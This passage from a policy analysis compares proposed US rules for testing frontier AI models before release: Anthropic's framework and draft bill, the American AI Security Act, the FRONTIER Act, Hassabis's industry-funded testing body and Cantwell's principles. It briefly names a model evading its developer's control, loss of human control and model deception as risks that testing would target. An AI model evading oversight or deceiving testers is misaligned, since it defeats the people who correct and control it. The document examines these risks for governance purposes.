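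Governments have begun to write guidance for this earlier period. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents during training and evaluation (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The British government plans to add reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses to a cybersecurity bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Reports will help others avoid the same mistakes, but Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in August that detecting incidents after they happen would not be enough.

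Laboratory rules can't replace a check before release either. They would have helped protect Hugging Face, but they do nothing about a customer who asks a properly contained and carefully trained model to help with a crime.

### Who can justify the pass mark?

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic aircraft failures from an accident rate they were prepared to accept. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent rate for AI. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every policy it originally studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop a biological weapon. These thresholds define when a company should take more care, but not how much risk is acceptable once it has done so.

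Risks and benefits are also harder to weigh for AI. A cancer patient can accept a dangerous drug because they may also benefit from it. A new AI model may benefit programmers while other people suffer cyberattacks carried out with it, and schoolchildren may be using the same model to learn chemistry.

However, the older pass marks are less scientific than they look. People chose the 2.5% false-positive rate in drug trials, and the FAA certified airliners for decades before it attached probabilities to its legal terms in 1982. An AI regulator could start with a comparison, as AISI did in its virus study. Suppose 4% of non-experts can write a workable plan with the internet alone and 20% can with a model's help. The regulator could require safeguards that bring the second figure below 6%. The 6% limit would still be a judgement about acceptable risk, but people could see it and argue about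 it.

The regulator should compare each new model with what people can do without AI. If it compared each model with the last one it approved, small increases in risk could add up, as they can under the FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices.

#### Rules that age quickly

Even a well-chosen pass mark may not last. AISI's December 2025 figures showed that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI has since found that the pace has increased. The FAA took 20 months to turn its 2022 proposal on hidden failures into a final rule. Even at the eight-month doubling rate, the tasks would have become almost six times as long in that time.

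This is a good reason to keep specific tests and scores out of statutes, but a weaker reason not to publish them, since a regulator can date its guidance and replace it, as the FAA does with its circulars. Secret thresholds go out of date just as fast, and fewer people are able to notice when they do.

### Models that nobody can recall

The FAA can ground an aircraft and the FDA can take a drug off the market. Neither remedy works for an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download and run. People who already have a copy can keep it, change it and remove its safeguards. AISI studied one form of protection, leaving dangerous material out of the training data of biological models. This worked, but might not survive fine-tuning.

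This makes a check before release more important for open-weight models than for others, because the regulator gets only one chance. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, treats the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap in the UK's rules. But a single strict check could also harm researchers and small companies, who use open-weight models because they can inspect and adapt them. If the regulator refused a useful model by mistake, they would lose it for good.

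The check would also miss developers abroad. Regulators can keep an unapproved aircraft out of their country's airports, but a model can cross a border as a file. In 2026 AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the US restricted a dangerous model in January, people might be able to download a comparable model by the summer.

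A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. Countries also do not always compete to have the weakest rules. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug regulation was looser than American regulation for a long time, then moved closer to it. This is only partly reassuring, because a foreign drug company needs permission to sell in a rich market, whereas a developer that gives its model away may not care about sales there.

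### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Approval can protect big companies from competition because much of its cost is the same for everyone. If a review costs $2 million in staff and legal fees, that is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. According to Carpenter's work, approval is also easier to run when there are only a few producers to watch, so a regulator may find a concentrated industry convenient even if it never sets out to favour anyone.

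Unpublished rules could make the advantage larger, as Stan argued about the American framework. A small company then has to pay for the review and also find out what it requires, perhaps by hiring people who know the officials. Publishing the rules would remove the cost of finding out, but the company would still have to pay for the review. A government could reduce that cost by exempting small developers whose models aren't especially capable, or by paying for their tests. It couldn't safely exempt a small developer with a very dangerous model.

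Some opponents of approval would rely on lawsuits instead, so that companies pay for the harm they cause but can otherwise release what they like. Carpenter thinks they may be right, but notes that many industries already have both approval and liability. Courts also need some idea of what a careful company would have done. In a 1932 case cited by Kierans and colleagues, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the tug lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A published standard for containing dangerous tests would make it easier for a judge to decide whether an AI developer had been equally careless.

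## What would published rules for frontier AI testing contain, and who would enforce them?

American lawmakers and AI companies proposed several sets of testing rules in 2026. Under most of them, developers could tell from public rules whether they are covered, and would have to publish some information about their tests. The proposals differ on whether a developer must wait for a decision before releasing a model, and on how much the government must prove to stop a release. By early December, Congress had passed none of them.

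### From Amodei's essay to Anthropic's bill

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

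The framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the full version, question the company and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

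The framework gives lawmakers several options for enforcement. In one, an agency could act against a developer on four grounds:

- The developer hasn't published the required reports.
- Its evaluator was biased or unqualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models in use, despite their safeguards.

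The agency could seek fines or a ban on new releases until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model that people already use. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could prevent abuse of this power by forbidding the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency then couldn't use the fourth ground if the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger that government scientists had noticed.

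By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster that left over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or whose damage exceeded $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

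The draft is narrower than the June framework. It leaves out automated research as a ground for blocking a model. The framework mentioned imminent danger as a reason to let the agency act before a court had ruled, but the draft requires imminent danger before anyone can stop a model at all. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House.

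Under Anthropic's proposed bill, only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and only through the court, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in this provision because the government took its models offline in June without going to a judge. The provision would also protect Anthropic's competitors.

### Three plans from Congress

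The American AI Security Act would make NSA review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would check whether the model posed serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

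The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June with four colleagues. Seven weeks later they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework is good enough.

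The verifier would fill a gap in California's law, which lets developers set their own limits. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards only once its model broke into seven of ten practice networks. An auditor could check whether the developer kept that promise, but a verifier could tell the developer that the threshold was too high.

The bill would also let the Commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

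Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published AI safety principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set safety standards, and that the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Cantwell hasn't yet written a bill or decided how to enforce the rules.

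### Hassabis's plan and how FINRA works

In July Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would mostly fund the body, which he modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 member firms, sends examiners to inspect the firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The SEC supervises FINRA, publishes most of its proposed rules for comment, and can reject them. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

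Brokers therefore pay for their regulator, but a government agency can overrule it. Without the SEC, FINRA would be closer to a trade association that disciplines its own members. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, without prior SEC review. A private AI body that could keep models off the market would probably need similar supervision to survive a legal challenge. Hassabis wants federal oversight but doesn't say which agency would provide it.

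Under his plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own hidden tests.

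The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded tester with the credit-rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. FINRA reduces this conflict of interest by giving public members more board seats than the industry, though those members can drift from the public's priorities. The Council's article recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment and that people who take no industry money write the safety standards.

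FINRA also depends less on any one member than an AI body would, because it collects fees from thousands of firms. If five AI companies each paid $40 million towards a $200 million budget, any one of them could threaten to leave and take a fifth of the budget with it. Congress could remove that threat by making membership and fees compulsory, as they are for brokers.

An AI testing body would also hold more dangerous information than FINRA, whose examiners' findings aren't national security assets in themselves. The AI body's early access to every leading company's models would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

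### The proposals compared

| | Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Hassabis's body | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Cantwell's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Scores on chosen benchmarks | Covered models, under Commerce Department regulations | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for large companies | Frontier models under NIST standards |
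| Required tests | Developer's tests, then an independent evaluator | Cyber, biological and other high-risk abilities, including deception | NSA review of cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | Developer's assessments, yearly audit, licensed verifier for the largest companies | Continuous tests by government and outside groups |
| Time limit | No waiting period | Up to 30 days | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | No waiting period | None stated |
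| When time runs out | Does not apply | Not stated | Developer may release | Does not apply | Not stated |
| Who can block, and on what proof | A federal judge, for a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | Nobody at first; later, the body could, if the model failed its tests | The NSA, in effect, if the developer rejects its recommendations | The Commerce secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Undecided |
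| Appeal | A judge decides first; the framework adds fast court review | Not stated | No special route in MeriTalk's account | No special route in Crowell & Moring's account | Undecided |
| What is published | Safety framework, test summaries, risk reports, evaluators' reviews | Technical details, which developers are encouraged to publish | No public reports in MeriTalk's account | Safety framework, model reports, redacted audits | Risks and how developers reduce them |

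A developer can usually challenge an agency's final decision in court, even if the law sets up no special appeals process, but the case could continue after the model is no longer in commercial use.

#### Who has to prove what?

Amodei compares his plan with the FAA, but Anthropic's framework reverses the burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer has to persuade the FAA first, whereas under Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act, a developer that has published the required documents can release a model unless the government stops it. Hassabis's plan would eventually require a model to pass testing before release, which is closer to aviation. The American AI Security Act makes the developer wait up to 60 days.

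When the government could act will also depend on how the law defines "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending". Read literally, this would let the Commerce secretary act against a model that could already help someone build a biological weapon, even if an attack might be years away. If Anthropic's bill used a narrower definition, the government might have to show that an attack was about to happen.

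#### How much risk is acceptable?

Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits, and one verifier puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another verifier puts the chance at 1 in 20, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model fails.

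Each verifier would propose its own methods for the Commerce Department to approve, so a developer might look for the most optimistic verifier. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had warned about the problem. This would give verifiers a reason to be careful, but the penalty would come after the mistake. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

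#### Can the trigger keep up?

The compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act is ten times as high as Anthropic's. The Act counts later training by the developer as well as the original run, so it would cover a model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 2 × 10²⁵ afterwards. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

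Anthropic expects this problem and suggests moving to a threshold based on abilities. Hassabis proposes starting with such a threshold, but developers then wouldn't know for certain whether a model was covered until they had trained it.

### One model under two bills

Suppose both the American AI Security Act and Anthropic's draft were law. A developer has built a model that can break into a typical company's network in 40 minutes without human help, and it is ready for release on 1 March.

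Under the American AI Security Act, the developer gives the NSA access that day, and the NSA does not have to show at any point that an attack is likely. The NSA finishes on 31 March and recommends identity checks for customers who use the model for security work. The developer needs two weeks to set these up, so it releases the model on 14 April.

Suppose the NSA is short of staff, extends the review to 30 April and still doesn't finish. The developer can release the model on 1 May without the identity checks, even though the model is just as dangerous. If the NSA could review six models in 60 days and developers submitted ten, four could reach the public without a completed review. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it makes safety depend on the NSA's workload. Congress could let a judge grant more time if the government showed that a particular model was dangerous.

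Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could probably release the model on 1 March, since neither CNA nor Baker Botts mentions a waiting period. If an evaluator completes an assessment on 10 March and finds an imminent risk, it has until 13 March to tell the Commerce Department, which asks a judge to suspend the model.

The 40-minute test shows that the model can break into a network. The government must also show a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe. If an average break-in costs $5 million, attackers would need 200 break-ins to cause $1 billion in damage, and the judge might decide not to add up the damage from separate attacks. Evidence that the model could shut down a power grid, or that criminals were already planning a major attack with it, would make the case much stronger. Without such evidence, the judge might well refuse the government's request, and customers could keep using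 the model without identity checks.

The first bill may therefore delay a harmless model for up to two months. Anthropic's draft would rarely do that, but it could leave a dangerous model on sale while the government gathered evidence. If the developer had published the model's weights on 1 March, the government could not recall the copies even if it won in court.

### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy proposed five questions for judging the White House's unpublished framework. They work equally well for the bills.

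1. **What makes a model subject to review?** Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act answer this with figures that a developer can check before training. The American AI Security Act leaves the details to regulations.
2. **How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out?** The American AI Security Act sets a limit and allows release by default, as De Mooy recommends. She would also restrict the government to five possible decisions: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law.
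3. **Who gets early access, and who decides?** De Mooy put the number of organisations with early access at about 100 in August. The proposals compared here say little about how to choose them.
4. **What can a developer do about a wrong decision?** Besides written reasons and an appeal, De Mooy wants the government to tell the developer how to get the restriction lifted. Anthropic's draft offers strong protection, because a judge has to approve the suspension.
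5. **What will the public learn, and when?** De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. An agency that failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general. The FRONTIER Act would produce many documents about companies, but these wouldn't tell the public whether the government used its own powers fairly.

### Should the government review models at all?

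Amodei explains the case against early regulation well. Regulators often lack the information to weigh costs and benefits, and the effects of a new technology are hard to predict until it has spread. For these reasons, Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025. Amodei changed his mind after the company's Mythos Preview model showed how good AI had become at finding software flaws. This evidence supports testing cyber abilities more than it supports testing dangers that nobody has yet measured well.

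Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. Developers update their models almost weekly, so he would regulate the company instead of each model. Private bodies authorised by the government would compete to certify developers. Developers could choose to take part, and those that did would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

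Competition among certifiers could produce better methods, but it could also reward the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards against this. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty a family's bank account, the legal protection might prevent the family from recovering the money from the developer. The FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers, but it requires the largest developers to hire one.

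Other opponents distrust the companies that ask for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most small companies, though a well-funded newcomer could reach them before making a profit.

People who fear government abuse have a stronger objection. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the export-control order against Anthropic had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any inconvenient company, according to TechCentral. Officials would keep that power under a new review system unless Congress also restricted it, as Anthropic's draft tries to do.

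#### Could the industry regulate itself?

Hassabis argues that industry money could attract leading experts and pay for large-scale tests. An industry body could also update its tests faster than a government agency usually changes its rules. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed his plan within a day. Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior AI adviser until June, had ruled out the main alternative, saying "there will not be an FDA for AI".

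Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, replied that without penalties a standard is "only a suggestion". His criticism applies mainly to the first, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, because passing the tests would later become compulsory. But Hassabis sets no date for the change and doesn't say who would decide when the tests are ready, so the voluntary stage could last for years. It is also unclear how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

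Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews. OpenAI's proposal, published in June, relies on an evaluator that couldn't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Self-regulation could also conflict with competition law. Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if necessary, but competitors that agree to delay their products risk an antitrust case. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered by Representative Latta of Ohio, would exempt companies that work together in good faith to reduce certain AI security risks.

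### What happens to the bills now?

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce the American AI Security Act, which is before two House committees, and the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft earlier in November.

Democrats will control both houses, but they haven't agreed on a plan. Cantwell may chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and an aide said her principles could become several bills. Mark Warner, who may lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a testing process run by NIST. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

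Some Republicans also support new rules. John Thune and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory tests by the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

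State laws may be the hardest issue to settle. The Great American AI Act would have blocked states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In June, Anthropic said that Congress shouldn't override state laws without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws, so Congress would have to judge whether the bill meets that condition.

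In early December lawmakers still hadn't agreed on the core of a federal law or on what to do about the states, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But Trump prefers "self-policing", and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to pass a law over his veto.
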